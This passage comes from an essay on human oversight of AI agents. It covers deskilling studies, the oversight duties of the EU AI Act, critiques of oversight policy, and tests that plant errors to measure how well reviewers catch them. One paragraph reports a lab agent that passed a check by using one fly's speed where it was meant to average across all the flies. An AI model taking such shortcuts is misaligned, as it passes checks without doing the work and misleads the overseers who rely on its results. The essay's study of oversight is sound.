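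The most direct evidence they cite is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

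A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with AI, and the doctors' workload or mix of patients may have changed. The study also measured only how well doctors worked alone, so it didn't test whether they noticed the AI's mistakes. Doctors who get worse at working alone would plausibly catch fewer of those mistakes, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma can't object when the AI overlooks it too.

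Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but people may use their brains less on an easier task without losing any ability. The three also rely on personal accounts from users who found it hard to stay attentive. None of this evidence measures how often the same overseers caught problems before and after a year of working with agents.

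Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents may change faster than people can adapt. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large or lasting the loss is.

The remedies they propose include regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. A 1996 study they cite, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, offers some support. Participants oversaw an automated engine monitor in a flight simulation, and some of them had to do the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures than participants whose monitoring had stayed automated throughout. The study showed a benefit for attention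 within a single session, but it did not test whether the practice maintains skill over several years.

For the shop, rotation might mean that each developer writes and repairs some of the payment code by hand every month. This takes time, so it makes the most sense for work where errors are serious and someone may have to take over from the agent. If the agent only tidies image files, the shop could probably let the skill fade.

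### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require employers to consider these problems for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants would.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 14 names automation bias and says that overseers should be enabled to remain aware of it. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

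These duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because an employer could teach every overseer what the bias is and gain very little protection. Explaining it to Skitka's students did not help them notice problems that their aid had failed to report. Most of the students in Bahner's study who had been warned that their aid could fail still missed its first silent failure.

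### False assurance or a duty that can be tested

Some critics think oversight duties can do harm by making unsafe systems look safe. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies help governments justify flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

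Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar criticism of AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They argue that an overseer needs adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control and the chance to intervene in time. In the products they observed, builders had put most effort into intervention, such as approval prompts, and neglected knowledge and observation. Users without these can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

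Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Reading everything agents produce is often impractical, though. Passi and Singh also describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

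Langer and colleagues are more hopeful that oversight duties can be made testable. With their signal detection approach, an employer can measure overseers' sensitivity to errors and their readiness to object, and find out what improves each. The test would mix planted errors with similar cases that are harmless. This would also answer part of Green's objection, because an agency could test its overseers before adopting a system and publish the results.

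A test would still cover only the errors that somebody thought of planting. The laboratory could not have tested whether reviewers would spot the single-fly shortcut unless someone there had already imagined it. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate, so an employer whose staff did poorly on the test could still claim to have trained them. Passi and Singh therefore want independent reviews, access to incident records, and enough time and authority for overseers to act on what they find.

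The two sides disagree most about what to do after a failed test. Suppose the reviewers of a hiring agent catch only 12 of 30 planted errors. More training or a better screen might raise that number, and the employer could then test the reviewers again. On Green's view, the employer should not use the agent in the meantime, because it has no evidence that the reviewers would protect the applicants.
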